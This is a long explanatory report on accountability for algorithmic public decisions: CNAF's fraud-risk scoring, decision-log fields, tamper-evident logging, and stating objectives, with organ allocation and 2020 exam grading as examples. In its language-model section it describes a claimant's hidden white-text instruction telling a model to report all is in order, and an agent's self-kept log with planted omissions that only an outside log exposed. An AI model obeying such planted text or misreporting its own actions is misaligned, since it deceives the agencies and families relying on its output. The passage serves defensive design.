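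But the same records also helped critics who think the model should look for underpayments too, because they can now argue from CNAF's own figures. CNAF says it wants every household to receive the right amount, but according to the note, its model looks only for overpayments. CNAF's reason is that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Even so, a quarter of the money its checks corrected in 2024 was owed to households.

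The sceptics also have to offer an alternative, and CNAF's ethics committee discussed one in November 2025. According to its minutes, the Council of Europe has urged public bodies since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean choosing cases at random or justifying any targeting very rigorously. In CNAF's random audits, 18% of files contained the kind of overpayment that the score is meant to detect. The score led to 166,000 checks in 2024. If CNAF had picked that many households at random, it would have found about 30,000 such overpayments and checked about 136,000 households that had none. Random selection spreads this burden evenly, while a good model reduces it but concentrates it on poorer families.

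CNAF plans to compare its model with random selection and with a simple rule of checking the households that received the most money over six months. Sceptics should want this comparison, because if the simple rule finds nearly as many large overpayments, CNAF will struggle to justify scoring 13.8 million households every month. CNAF has promised to share the monitoring results with its ethics committee, but it should also publish them.

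### Keep the duties light

Supporters of light duties begin with the harm caused by delay. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster and describes excessive bureaucracy as an obstacle to better public services. It keeps safeguards for civil rights and privacy, but applies its main risk-management duties only to "high-impact" uses.

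In November 2025, the European Commission made a narrower case when it proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. It argued that delays over standards and supervisory authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Agencies and companies would have had to pay to meet requirements whose practical meaning was still unsettled. This is a sensible reason to wait for the standards, but not to weaken the duties once the standards exist.

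Pre-filled income declarations at CNAF are a good example of the benefits that a delay could hold back. CNAF extended them to most of France in March 2025, using data from employers and social-security bodies. A year later, it reported that claimants were approving 96% of them without asking for changes. Claimants who don't have to work out the right figure can't miscalculate it, so this kind of automation prevents overpayments that CNAF would otherwise have to find with a risk score.

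CNAF also uses its data to contact people who may be missing out on a benefit. If a new tool could find 10,000 households that were each missing €100 a month, six months of extra paperwork before launch would cost those households €6 million. The argument against delay is much weaker for a tool that picks people to investigate, because delaying it costs the treasury money but spares some families a needless inspection. Light duties therefore make most sense for tools that offer people something and can't take anything away. BOSCO wouldn't qualify, even though it distributes a subsidy, because its mistakes left eligible people without it.

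A useful tool can also increase the scrutiny that the critics dislike. CNAF expects pre-filling to make many older checks unnecessary and plans to move some of the freed staff time to checks that its risk score selects.

The strongest reply to the case for light duties is that nobody has shown the benefits. In September 2026 the British campaign group Open Rights Group called for binding rules on AI in government. Its press release, *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI*, cites a government claim that AI could save between £45 billion and £87 billion a year. The group considers such claims unproven and warns that errors, lawsuits and the need for human oversight could leave taxpayers worse off. The release gives no estimate of its own, so it doesn't show that the claimed savings are false. But a government that wants lighter duties because its tools work needs evidence that they do,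 and getting that evidence requires the testing and monitoring that lighter duties would reduce.

### Where the five views part

Nearly everyone in this debate wants agencies to keep some records. One disagreement is over what a person should learn from the log of her own case. The French ombudsman, Claire Hédon, published a report on benefit checks in April 2026. In Boursorama's *Lutte contre la fraude sociale*, she says people need to know whether an algorithm prompted a check and when a human stepped in, so that they can contest the check. Talbert would accept general categories of information, while Cobbe and colleagues want the log to show what the official saw and did.

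They also differ over what a written objective can achieve. Advocates of procedural records want CNAF to put in writing its decision to look only for overpayments, so that a court or parliament can question it. Wang and colleagues would add that a clearly stated goal may still be the wrong one, or one that no prediction can help achieve. How an agency measures its goal raises a similar problem. Published code wouldn't reveal that CNAF trained its model on random audits, whereas France Travail used 60,000 past checks, some of which staff had chosen because a case already looked suspicious.

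Whether to publish the weights or show them only to inspectors depends largely on how often people change their behaviour to beat a published rule, and on how much of a burden that is for them.

Supporters of light duties have to explain who will keep checking a system after launch. CNAF built its previous model on data from 2015 to 2017 and used it until the end of 2025, although the government reformed an in-work benefit in 2019 and housing aid in 2021. Retraining more often would have kept the model closer to the current rules. But retraining can also train a model on checks that the model itself prompted, which is why CNAF freezes each version for several years.

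The legal right to see a system can be much stronger than the access people get in practice. Civio needed seven years of appeals to get an order to release one program's code. CNAF, by contrast, published its current code while the lawsuit against it was still under way.

The deepest disagreement is over who can reject a system. CNAF's ethics committee can prompt corrections and a court can strike a system down, but both usually get involved after an agency has decided to build it. The sceptics want someone to have the power to reject a system before that decision, while supporters of light duties fear that this person would do so too often.

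## What a decision log must contain

In March, the housing agency's model gives a family of four a score of 97. A reviewer suspends the family's payment and asks for bank statements, which show nothing wrong. By then the family has missed April's rent and wants to challenge the suspension. The family's chances of success depend heavily on what the agency wrote down in March.

A full log entry might look like this:

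| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Score calculated 3 March, 06:10; reviewer's decision 3 March, 14:20 |
| Inputs and sources | Rent €900 a month (claim form, May last year); income €1,100 a month (employer's return, January); four people (claim form, May last year) |
| Versions | Model version 2; benefit rules in force since 1 January |
| Score | 97, meaning that the household ranks above 97% of the others |
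| Threshold | 95, which selects the top 1,000 of 20,000 households |
| Official | Reviewer 14, who has authority to suspend payments |
| Screen | Score, rent and income |
| Action | Suspended the €400 monthly payment from 1 April; asked for bank statements |
| Grounds | Rent looks too high for the declared income, so the household may have other income; section 8 of the benefit rules allows suspension during a check |
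| Appeal | Review office within 30 days of the letter, then the housing tribunal |

The family moved to a cheaper flat in January and told the agency, which now pays benefit on a rent of €650. The update never reached the data that the model uses. The family can point to the €900 in this entry and show that the agency already had the right figure.

If the agency had left out the source of the rent figure, the family could still see that €900 was wrong, but nobody could tell whether the family had failed to report the move or the agency had failed to update the model's data. An auditor would also have no quick way to find other households with out-of-date rents.

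A decision log must record the model version so that others can confidently rerun the calculation and an auditor can sort the 1,000 selected households by version. Otherwise, a fault introduced in version 2 may be hidden in a yearly average. The log must also record the version of the benefit rules, because a payment that was correct in December may be too high under January's rules. It must include the threshold so that a reader can tell whether 97 was barely enough to trigger a review or far more than enough.

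The two times are good evidence of whether the official reviewed the cases at all. If reviewer 14 logged 20 suspensions between 14:00 and 15:00, she spent an average of three minutes on each. The times also show when she gave her grounds, and American courts distrust reasons given after the decision, as Brandes explains in *Record Sufficiency* (2026). In 2020 the Supreme Court restated that a court reviews an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency can later elaborate on those grounds but can't add new ones.

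The log must identify the official, because otherwise no one can check that she had the power to suspend payments or compare her decisions with her colleagues'. The family's copy needs only a staff code.

Losing the grounds probably does the most damage. A reader who saw a high score followed by a suspension would reasonably conclude that the score was the reason. In English law, an official named by statute as the decision-maker can take advice but can't delegate the whole decision. She may have to show that she didn't simply adopt the model's output, and grounds that refer to a fact in the file are some of the best evidence she could offer. The family needs the grounds too, because its best argument is that a rent of €650 doesn't look too high for its income.

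The log also needs a short entry for each of the 19,000 households that the agency left alone. Otherwise an auditor could see which households the model selected, but not which households in nearly the same circumstances it did not select.

### Ten questions and a test

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, starts from what a later reader needs to do with a record: explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. To decide what belongs in the record, Brandes imagines one that leaves a single question unanswered and asks which of the four tasks becomes impossible. Ten questions survive this test:

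1. What did somebody assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can anyone work the decision out again, and which parts can't they repeat?
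10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

The housing entry does badly on several of these questions. For example, it doesn't give an end date for the suspension. The gap on the seventh question is more serious. If a suspension automatically prompts a check by the tax office, an official there may read "suspended" as "cheated". A line stating that the suspension doesn't establish an overpayment would be easy to add. Answering the eighth question would have helped this family, because an entry stating that the suspension depends on a rent of €900 gives the agency a reason to lift it once that figure turns out to be wrong.

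Brandes then tested how much of this a computer can check. The test used three invented records, about a dataset label, an image licence and a change to a clinical trial, and a schema, which is a machine-readable template that specifies the fields a record must have. Brandes made 164 defective copies of the records, each with one fault. Of these, 51 lacked a required part. The other 113 had a blank answer, lacked a field that their subject area required, or contradicted themselves, for instance by citing evidence that the record didn't list.

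The schema rejected all 51 copies with a missing part and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Three further checks caught the remaining faults, but Brandes acknowledges designing both the faults and the checks, so this result proves little.

Two more invented records are more informative because both passed every check. The first falsely described a disputed decision about a label as unanimous. Nothing in the record revealed this, and only a log kept by somebody else could have exposed it. The second was truthful, but the decision-maker had misapplied the rule. A reader who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and would know where to send an objection. A welfare log should likewise let an outsider find the agency's mistakes.

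Brandes also examined 25 real records from a public database, set up under the EU's Digital Services Act, in which online platforms explain why they restricted content. Each record came from a different platform, among them Reddit and Airbnb. In 18 records (24 on a stricter reading), no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for this. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". None of the records gave a route of appeal, but the law puts that information in a separate notice to the user, which Brandes didn't examine.

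A language model graded the 25 records and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. All but two of the records came from a single day, and they concern online content rather than benefits. The ten questions are a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether such a record helps readers challenge a decision more successfully.

Even so, the word "VIDE" is a reason not to rely on compulsory fields alone. Somebody also has to read a sample of the entries. Software can help by comparing them, since a reviewer who gives 150 families identical grounds probably hasn't considered each case. Brandes found the same kind of repetition in the schema's own example records, which gave one route of appeal for five unrelated kinds of decision.

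### Proving that nobody changed the log

After the family complains, someone at the agency might correct the rent figure in the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash, or digest, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it.

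In a simplified version, each entry's digest is the last two digits of the sum of its score and the previous digest, starting from 10. Three households with scores of 97, 96 and 99 then have digests of 07, 03 and 02. If somebody later changes the first score to 94, the digests become 04, 00 and 99, all different from the originals. Real digests are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same digest.

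The culprit could still recalculate every digest after the altered entry. To prevent this, the agency can send the latest digest every evening to an outsider, such as the national audit office. Anyone can then check the log against the audit office's copy. A match proves that nobody has altered the entries since that evening, though an entry that was false when the reviewer wrote it will also pass.

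A commitment lets an agency prove that it fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. On 1 March the housing agency takes the model, the threshold and a long random number, calculates a digest of all three and publishes only the digest. It scores the households on 3 March. If the family appeals in June, the agency gives the model, threshold and random number to an auditor, who recalculates the digest. If the result matches the published digest, the agency had settled on that model and threshold by 1 March. The random number stops outsiders from guessing what the agency committed to. Without it, if the threshold were the only secret and had to be a whole number from 90 to 99, anyone could calculate ten digests and see which one matched.

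The auditor can then rerun the family's score. To convince people who can't see the model, the agency would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes a protocol that combines the two techniques to produce logs that let the public verify that an agency made all its decisions under the same policy. *Accountable Algorithms*, a talk abstract from Microsoft, presents such proofs as evidence for courts and legislatures, which rarely review whether real decisions were correct or followed the rule.

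Commitments also make random checks more credible. An agency that picks 100 households at random could repeat the draw until it gets the names it wants. It can't do this if it commits in advance to the method and to a starting number, and combines that number with one it doesn't control, such as the result of that evening's lottery.

A commitment proves nothing about whether the rule is lawful. Robodebt's averaging formula would have passed this test.

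The third technique, remote attestation, provides evidence about the computer that does the processing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies it to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide its scoring guide from applicants, who might tailor their applications to the model, but an appeal board needs to know that the agency used the approved guide.

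In this design the model runs inside a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. When the area starts up, the processor calculates a digest of everything in it, including the model, its standard instructions and the scoring guide. The processor then signs the digest with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. An outside verifier compares the digest with a manifest, a public list of approved digests that the agency signed when it adopted the policy. For each application, the sealed area also signs a bundle containing a digest of the original file, a digest of the text the model read, the time and the model's output.

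The bundle lets an appeal board confirm that the approved model processed the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the bundle doesn't show whether the model is biased or the scoring guide makes sense. The board also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. An agency that maintains the manifest itself has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to maintain it. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how much it would slow an agency down.

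### What nobody wrote down

Hash chains, commitments and attestation protect only records that exist. Suppose the agency claims that an official authorised every suspension, and its log contains three suspensions, each with an authorisation. If the agency had also suspended a fourth family without authorisation and never logged it, the log would be identical, including its digests. No test that uses only the log can therefore rule out an unlogged suspension.

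*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this argument formally. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails with little supervision, but the reasoning applies to any organisation that keeps its own log. To support a claim that everything followed the rules, the organisation needs records kept by someone outside its control that would reveal a missing entry. One well-documented exception is enough to disprove the claim.

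Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

If the treasury runs the payment ledger, it is the obvious second body to record the housing agency's suspensions. If the agency logs 312 suspensions in a year and the ledger shows 315 stopped payments, three families have lost money without a log entry. A suspension in the log with no stopped payment in the ledger also needs an explanation. To find missing scores, the auditor can compare the log with the benefits roll. If the roll lists 20,000 households and the log has 19,960 scores, 40 are missing.

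A second record helps only with the events it captures. If an official phones a claimant and talks her into withdrawing her claim, neither the log nor the ledger will show why she withdrew it.

Zhao proposes that anyone making a claim such as "An official authorises every suspension" should settle four things before an auditor looks at any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The example would then cover every payment that the ledger shows as stopped in March, under a named version of the authorisation policy, and the auditor would check it against the ledger and a separate register of authorisations. The auditor could then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

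A verdict of "undecidable" is uncomfortable when a family has lost its rent money. Zhao wants the auditor to name the missing record and report its loss as a separate failing, but doesn't say who should bear the uncertainty. In benefit appeals, it seems fair for the agency to bear most of it, because the agency decides what to log and is responsible for keeping those records. If missing grounds counted against the claimant, an agency could win appeals by keeping worse records.

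### What logging does to the people who log

In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems about the effects of record-keeping. Fifty-eight said it had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 described the change as positive. Some said their colleagues had become more careful or more thorough.

But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to records to meet performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. A hash chain with an outside copy of the digests would expose this by showing that somebody had rewritten old entries, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from writing convenient grounds in the first place.

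In 47% of cases, the organisation also used its records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some respondents linked record-keeping to colleagues becoming depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The times in the housing log could easily have this effect, because a manager could see that a reviewer spent three minutes on a suspension, as an auditor can, and make three minutes the target.

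If the agency asks for written grounds only when a reviewer disagrees with the model, reviewers may also learn that agreeing is the quickest way to finish a file. Asking for grounds in both cases removes that incentive but requires more writing.

Chappidi and colleagues recruited their respondents through an online panel, and most had five years of experience or less. They came from 21 countries and many sectors, including commerce and finance, and described their workplaces in their own words. The survey is good evidence that evasion happens, but it can't show how often caseworkers in a benefits office falsify a log. The researchers suggest that organisations adopt policies restricting the use of such records for monitoring workers. An agency could, for instance, show individual reviewers' times to auditors but only team averages to managers.

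### Language models and agents

Suppose the agency now has a language model read the bank statements and draft a summary for the reviewer. The log needs several new fields, starting with the prompt, which is the full text the model received. Part of the prompt is a standard instruction the agency wrote, and a small change to it ("list any unexplained deposits" instead of "list any deposits") can change what the reviewer sees about every family. The prompt may also include passages the software retrieved from the benefit rules. If the software retrieved last year's rules, the summary will be wrong, and nobody can find out why without those passages.

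A document from a claimant could contain a hidden instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the model to report that everything is in order. Bicakci's design removes hidden content, records what looked suspicious and keeps digests of both the original file and the cleaned text. Keeping both digests also protects honest claimants, because the cleaning step could delete something that helped their case.

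The exact version of a language model is harder to identify than that of the scoring model, which the agency controlled. A vendor may update a language model without changing the product name, or withdraw it. The agency should log the most specific version identifier the vendor offers, and the contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model. The agency should also keep the model's output, because it may be unable to reproduce that output by the time of an appeal.

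Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because most language models choose their words partly at random. If a model would report undeclared income in six out of ten runs on the same family's statements, a log with a single output wouldn't show that the result could easily have been different. Logging the randomness settings helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same answer. For decisions that could cost a family money, the agency could run the model several times and log every answer. It would have to log all of them, since an official who can keep only one may keep the one she prefers. A signed bundle of the kind that Bicakci proposes would prove that the chosen output was genuine, but it wouldn't show how many others the agency had discarded.

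In Brandes's terms, an honest entry would state that the agency can't reproduce the summary and explain why. Brandes would also record the model's output as evidence, apart from the decision, and state separately who adopted it and under which rule. Otherwise the model's fluent summary could easily be logged as the reviewer's grounds.

If the agency uses an agent that can look up records, send letters or suspend payments, the log has to include each tool call, meaning each request the agent makes to another program. It has to record the details of the request as well as its type. Zhao examines a draft internet standard whose minimum fields for agents' logs include the action requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. If the housing agency logged only those fields, an entry would read "suspend payment" with no household or amount.

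Approvals need the same precision. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one of them, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission covering it, so the click doesn't count as approval under the firm's policy. Likewise, before an agent suspends the family's €400, the reviewer should have to authorise it in the payment system, under her own login, for that household and that amount. This would prevent the agent from creating the authorisation itself, though it can't show whether the reviewer understood what she was approving.

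### How much to keep, and for how long

The EU's AI Act requires less detail than any of this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. That list does not apply to a benefits system, and the article does not mention an official's grounds or a route of appeal. Article 86 partly fills the gap by giving people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

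Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or have it developed, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, who use the system, such as the housing agency.

Six months is a short time to keep a log entry in a benefits case. The minimum period for the family's entry would end in early September, but a tribunal might not hear the appeal until the following spring. It would be better to keep each entry until every deadline for appeal has passed, and longer if a case is open.

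Technical standards may eventually supply more detail. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970, which covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a supporting information model. Zhao reports that this standard reached a final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and that a separate European logging standard was awaiting approval a month later. European standards bodies are also adopting the ISO/IEC text, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. Because the ISO/IEC standard is about events in AI systems, it may well leave out what the official did and why, so an agency should expect to add fields for both.

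Decision logs need little storage. At two kilobytes an entry, a year's scores for 20,000 households take up 40 megabytes, about as much as ten phone photos. Adding five megabytes of bank statements for each of the 1,000 reviewed households would take another five gigabytes. Logging every internal step can take much more space. Chappidi and colleagues cite research in which mobile apps produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

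Privacy is the harder problem, since these files could leak. Data protection law generally requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs, use it only for stated purposes and delete it when those purposes end. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The agency can instead keep the personal details in a separate file and put only their digest in the chain, computed with a random number so that nobody can guess the details from the digest. It can then delete the file and the random number without breaking the chain.

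Deleting too much data also makes a system harder to audit. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British court case about police face recognition, in which the system deleted the images of people it didn't match to a watchlist. This protected their privacy but hindered later attempts to assess whether the system was fair. A similar problem applies to the 19,000 households that the housing model didn't select. Their names and bank details can be deleted early, but an auditor will need their scores, districts and model versions for as long as anyone might ask which households were not selected.

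## Stating what the system is meant to achieve

The agency has to state its aim precisely enough for an outsider to notice when the system is serving a different one. The minister never said what "get housing payments right" means, so an outsider can learn from a log that reviewer 14 suspended a family's payment because its rent looked too high, but can't judge whether checking that family was a sensible way to achieve the aim.

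People disagree about whether a public goal can be stated precisely. Levy and colleagues give some support to the view that it can. Building an algorithm forces officials to define words like "risk", and a definition gives courts and campaigners something specific to challenge. But scholars of public policy have long called problems such as poverty "wicked", meaning that they have no clear boundaries or obvious solutions and involve conflicting interests. Officials tend to address only the part they can measure. Levy and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's complaint that algorithms turned a debate about what Americans owe each other into one about how to eliminate fraud. If she is right, defining the fraud target more precisely won't solve that problem.

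### Four meanings of "objective"

An agency can truthfully publish its system's "objective" and still leave out most of what a reviewer needs, because people use the word for four different things.

The policy objective is the goal stated in words. The training loss is the measure of error that developers minimise when they fit a model to past cases. A common loss for yes-or-no outcomes penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If a housing model gives a household a 60% chance of an overpayment and there isn't one, the penalty is about 0.9, and at 95% it is about 3. For the same predicted probability, missing a €50 overpayment carries the same penalty as missing one of €5,000. A developer can minimise this loss without knowing whether the minister cares about money, accuracy or hardship.

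People sometimes call the decision threshold the objective too, as when an agency says that its system "targets the riskiest 5%". An agency that cared only about money and spent €100 on each check would check every claim with an expected recovery above €100. The housing agency instead bases its threshold on its staffing budget, so the threshold doesn't show which checks the agency considers worthwhile.

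Constraints are limits that the system must respect however much it would gain by breaking them. For example, the agency might allow no more than 600 of its 1,000 reviews in either district. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses US tax audits to show that it can matter a great deal whether a concern is treated as a constraint or weighed against other goals. The Internal Revenue Service audits roughly 1% of individual returns or fewer each year. It wants to recover as much tax as it can, but it also has to estimate how much tax the whole population underpays, which requires auditing some returns that look ordinary.

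Henderson and colleagues write this down in two ways. In the first, the tax service minimises a single sum:

revenue lost by not auditing the best targets + α × error in the estimate

In the first version, the number α sets how much revenue the service would give up for a better estimate, so a large enough gain in revenue can justify a bad estimate. In the second, the service maximises revenue while keeping the estimate's expected error and variability below fixed limits, and no gain in revenue can justify exceeding them. A published statement that the service "values both revenue and accuracy" is consistent with both versions and with any value of α.

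### Which claim comes first?

Suppose the housing agency has time to check one of two claims. Claim X has a 30% chance of a €500 overpayment, and claim Y has a 10% chance of a €3,000 overpayment. The agency would check X if it ranked claims by likelihood of overpayment, but Y if it ranked them by expected overpayment, which is €150 for X and €300 for Y.

Over many cases, the agency must weigh money recovered against intrusion. Checking 1,000 claims like X recovers €150,000 and bothers 700 households that owe nothing. Checking 1,000 like Y recovers €300,000 and bothers 900 such households. Choosing Y therefore brings in €150,000 more but puts another 200 households through a needless check, a gain of €750 for each extra household. A minister who prefers Y has implicitly decided that sparing a household a needless check is worth less than €750.

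For another claim, Z, there is a 20% chance that the agency is underpaying a family by €1,200 and no chance that it is overpaying them.

| Goal | Order of checks |
|---|---|
| Find the most overpayments | X (30%), Y (10%), Z (0%) |
| Recover the most money | Y (€300), X (€150), Z (costs €240) |
| Correct the most money in either direction | Y (€300), Z (€240), X (€150) |
| The same, but money owed to families counts double | Z (€480), Y (€300), X (€150) |

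Each claim ranks first under at least one goal. An agency that only wants to recover money has a reason not to check Z, because a check would probably lead it to pay out more. Better data would make the percentages and amounts more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a euro missing from a poor family's budget should count double. That is a political choice, and somebody makes it even if the agency never writes it down.

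### Putting numbers on a lung

The United States has made choices of this kind in public when allocating donated organs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for who is offered one. Until 2023, its rules for lungs sorted candidates into 36 groups in a fixed order, and distance from the donor's hospital counted before medical priority. A candidate 200 nautical miles away with a priority score of 50 ranked above one 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90, because the first distance zone ended at 250 nautical miles.

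The rules for allocating donor lungs were public, but nobody had expressed them as weights. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights from 6,466 ranked lists of candidates for adult donors' lungs. They fitted a formula that gave points for medical priority, distance, age and blood type, choosing the values that best reproduced the lists. In the fitted formula, being 143 miles closer was worth as much as 25 extra points of medical priority, and distance accounted for 81% of the score.

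That percentage depends on the range of values chosen for each factor. Stewart and colleagues compared the best and worst values of each factor, and their most distant candidate was 4,415 miles away. If they had capped distance at 1,000 miles, the same formula would have given it a share of about 48%. Distance would still have been the most important factor, but a published weight is hard to interpret without knowing the range it covers.

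The network then asked people what the priorities should be. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) reports that 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared pairs of factors. They favoured children, survival after the transplant, survival on the waiting list, and people whose biology makes them hard to match. Efficiency ranked low except among respondents from the organisations that recover organs. The participants volunteered, so they don't represent the public, but their answers differed greatly from the weights that Stewart and colleagues found in the old rules.

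The network's lung committee settled on a score out of 100. Urgency, meaning expected survival without a transplant, counts for 25 points, and expected survival after a transplant counts for another 25. Biological disadvantages count for 15, being under 18 for 20, having once donated an organ for 5, and efficient placement for 10. Each candidate is rated from 0 to 100 on each factor, and the computer multiplies each rating by the factor's weight and adds the results. For example, an urgency rating of 75.608 is worth 18.902 points.

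The committee also gave an ethical reason for the shape of the urgency scale. Points rise faster as death gets closer, because a person who can wait only four days loses a quarter of her remaining chance with each day, while a person who can wait 100 days loses 1%. If the committee had aimed to save as many days of life as possible, it would have counted each day equally.

Before the network adopted the score, it published simulations of several sets of weights. In the simulations, the old rules led to 435 deaths on the waiting list, and the chosen weights led to 260. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant would have cut deaths on the list to 231, but a slightly larger share of recipients would have died within two years (23.71% rather than 23.44%). People can reasonably object to the committee's choice, and they have the figures they need to do so. The review *Improving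 equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies of the new score found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths.

### Moving five points

In November 2025 the network's board raised the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight proportionally, so urgency fell from 25% to about 23.6%. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had found that more organs were going to candidates out of their order on the list, and that the increase coincided with the 2023 score. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives this as the reason for the change.

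Five points can reverse an order. Take two candidates who are alike except that one has an urgency rating of 80 and a placement rating of 40, and the other has 50 and 100. Under the old weights, the sicker candidate leads by 24 points to 22.5. Under the new ones she loses by 24.9 to 26.8, even if their ratings stay the same. (The board also replaced the distance scales, so real ratings would change too.)

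The 2021 simulations tested a similar change. Raising the placement weight from 10% to 15% increased waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269 and shortened the median distance from 353 to 283 miles. The match isn't exact, because the simulation took the extra points only from the two survival factors, but it suggests what the trade-off might be. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives the aims as shorter travel, simpler logistics and better compliance with the rules. An outsider could check all three in a year, but none of them concerns how many patients survive.

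According to *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* from the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the network's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change because its members feared that more of the sickest candidates would die waiting. The board used an emergency procedure and skipped the usual consultation. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July on a rule that was already in force. The foundation had by then collected nearly 350 comments through its website.

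Publishing the weights clearly changed the argument, because opponents could name the five points, say which patients would lose them and quote earlier forecasts. But they still had no power to stop the board. A published objective is useful to people who can already demand an answer, and the lung committee turned out to have only an advisory role.

The network's kidney rules had an even longer public history, which Robinson (2022) tells in *Voices in the Code*. An early proposal would have sent kidneys to the people who stood to gain the most years of life, which favoured younger and healthier patients. After years of hearings, objections and published simulations, the network adopted a compromise in 2014. The fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, and waiting time matters most for the rest. Robinson admires the process but warns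 that attention to the formula can distract people from decisions outside it, such as who gets onto the waiting list.

An explicit rule is also easier to repair. For years, a race-based equation for kidney function delayed when some Black patients began to earn waiting time. Because waiting time was a number in a known rule, the network could order hospitals to restore the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received a median of 1.7 years. The study it describes linked the policy to a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, though the rate declined afterwards.

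### A clear aim that people rejected

England's exam grading in 2020 is a strong argument against expecting too much from a stated objective. The government cancelled school exams because of Covid, and the Education Secretary directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. Ofqual published its aims in the spring and consulted on them.

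Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model mostly ignored the estimated grades. It predicted how many of each grade a school should get from the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. Suppose one pupil in 20 usually got the top grade in a school's physics class, and this year's class of 20 had no higher earlier attainment. If the teacher thought three pupils deserved the top grade, only the pupil ranked first would get it.

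The model achieved its national aim fairly well. About 28% of grades at A-level, the main qualification for university entry, were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. But about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils in very small groups kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they have more small classes. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep their teachers' estimate if it was higher, and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%.

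The public knew the objective, and the system largely met it. But the consultation hadn't vividly conveyed that a pupil could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils at her school had done. The objective to "maintain standards" sounds harmless until someone applies it to a named pupil. Ofqual published the full technical account of the model only on the day pupils got their results. The lung committee did better, because it published forecasts of who would live and die under each set of weights before the network adopted any of them. An agency that publishes its objective should also publish a few worked cases, including some in which a sympathetic person loses.

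### France's duty to disclose weights

French law gives individuals more detail than most countries' laws do. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a decree of 2017, a person who receives a decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed to it, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and what its parameters were. Where appropriate, the answer must include the weights as applied to that person's case. Larger public bodies must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms. Since July 2020, a decision that an agency makes entirely by algorithm is void if the agency does not mention the algorithm.

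The duty has exceptions, notably for information that would hamper the detection of offences. To protect the secrecy of universities' admissions panels, Parliament also gave universities special treatment when they rank applicants from Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that each university must at least publish its criteria after admissions end and say to what extent it used an algorithm, but the Council didn't require universities to publish the weights.

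The agencies that select people for checks have been slow to comply. CNAF published its current weights more than nine years after the law, and France Travail has withheld the rules that combine its variables. Both run fraud-control systems, where the exception for detecting offences gives agencies the best excuse not to publish, so their record may well be worse than average.

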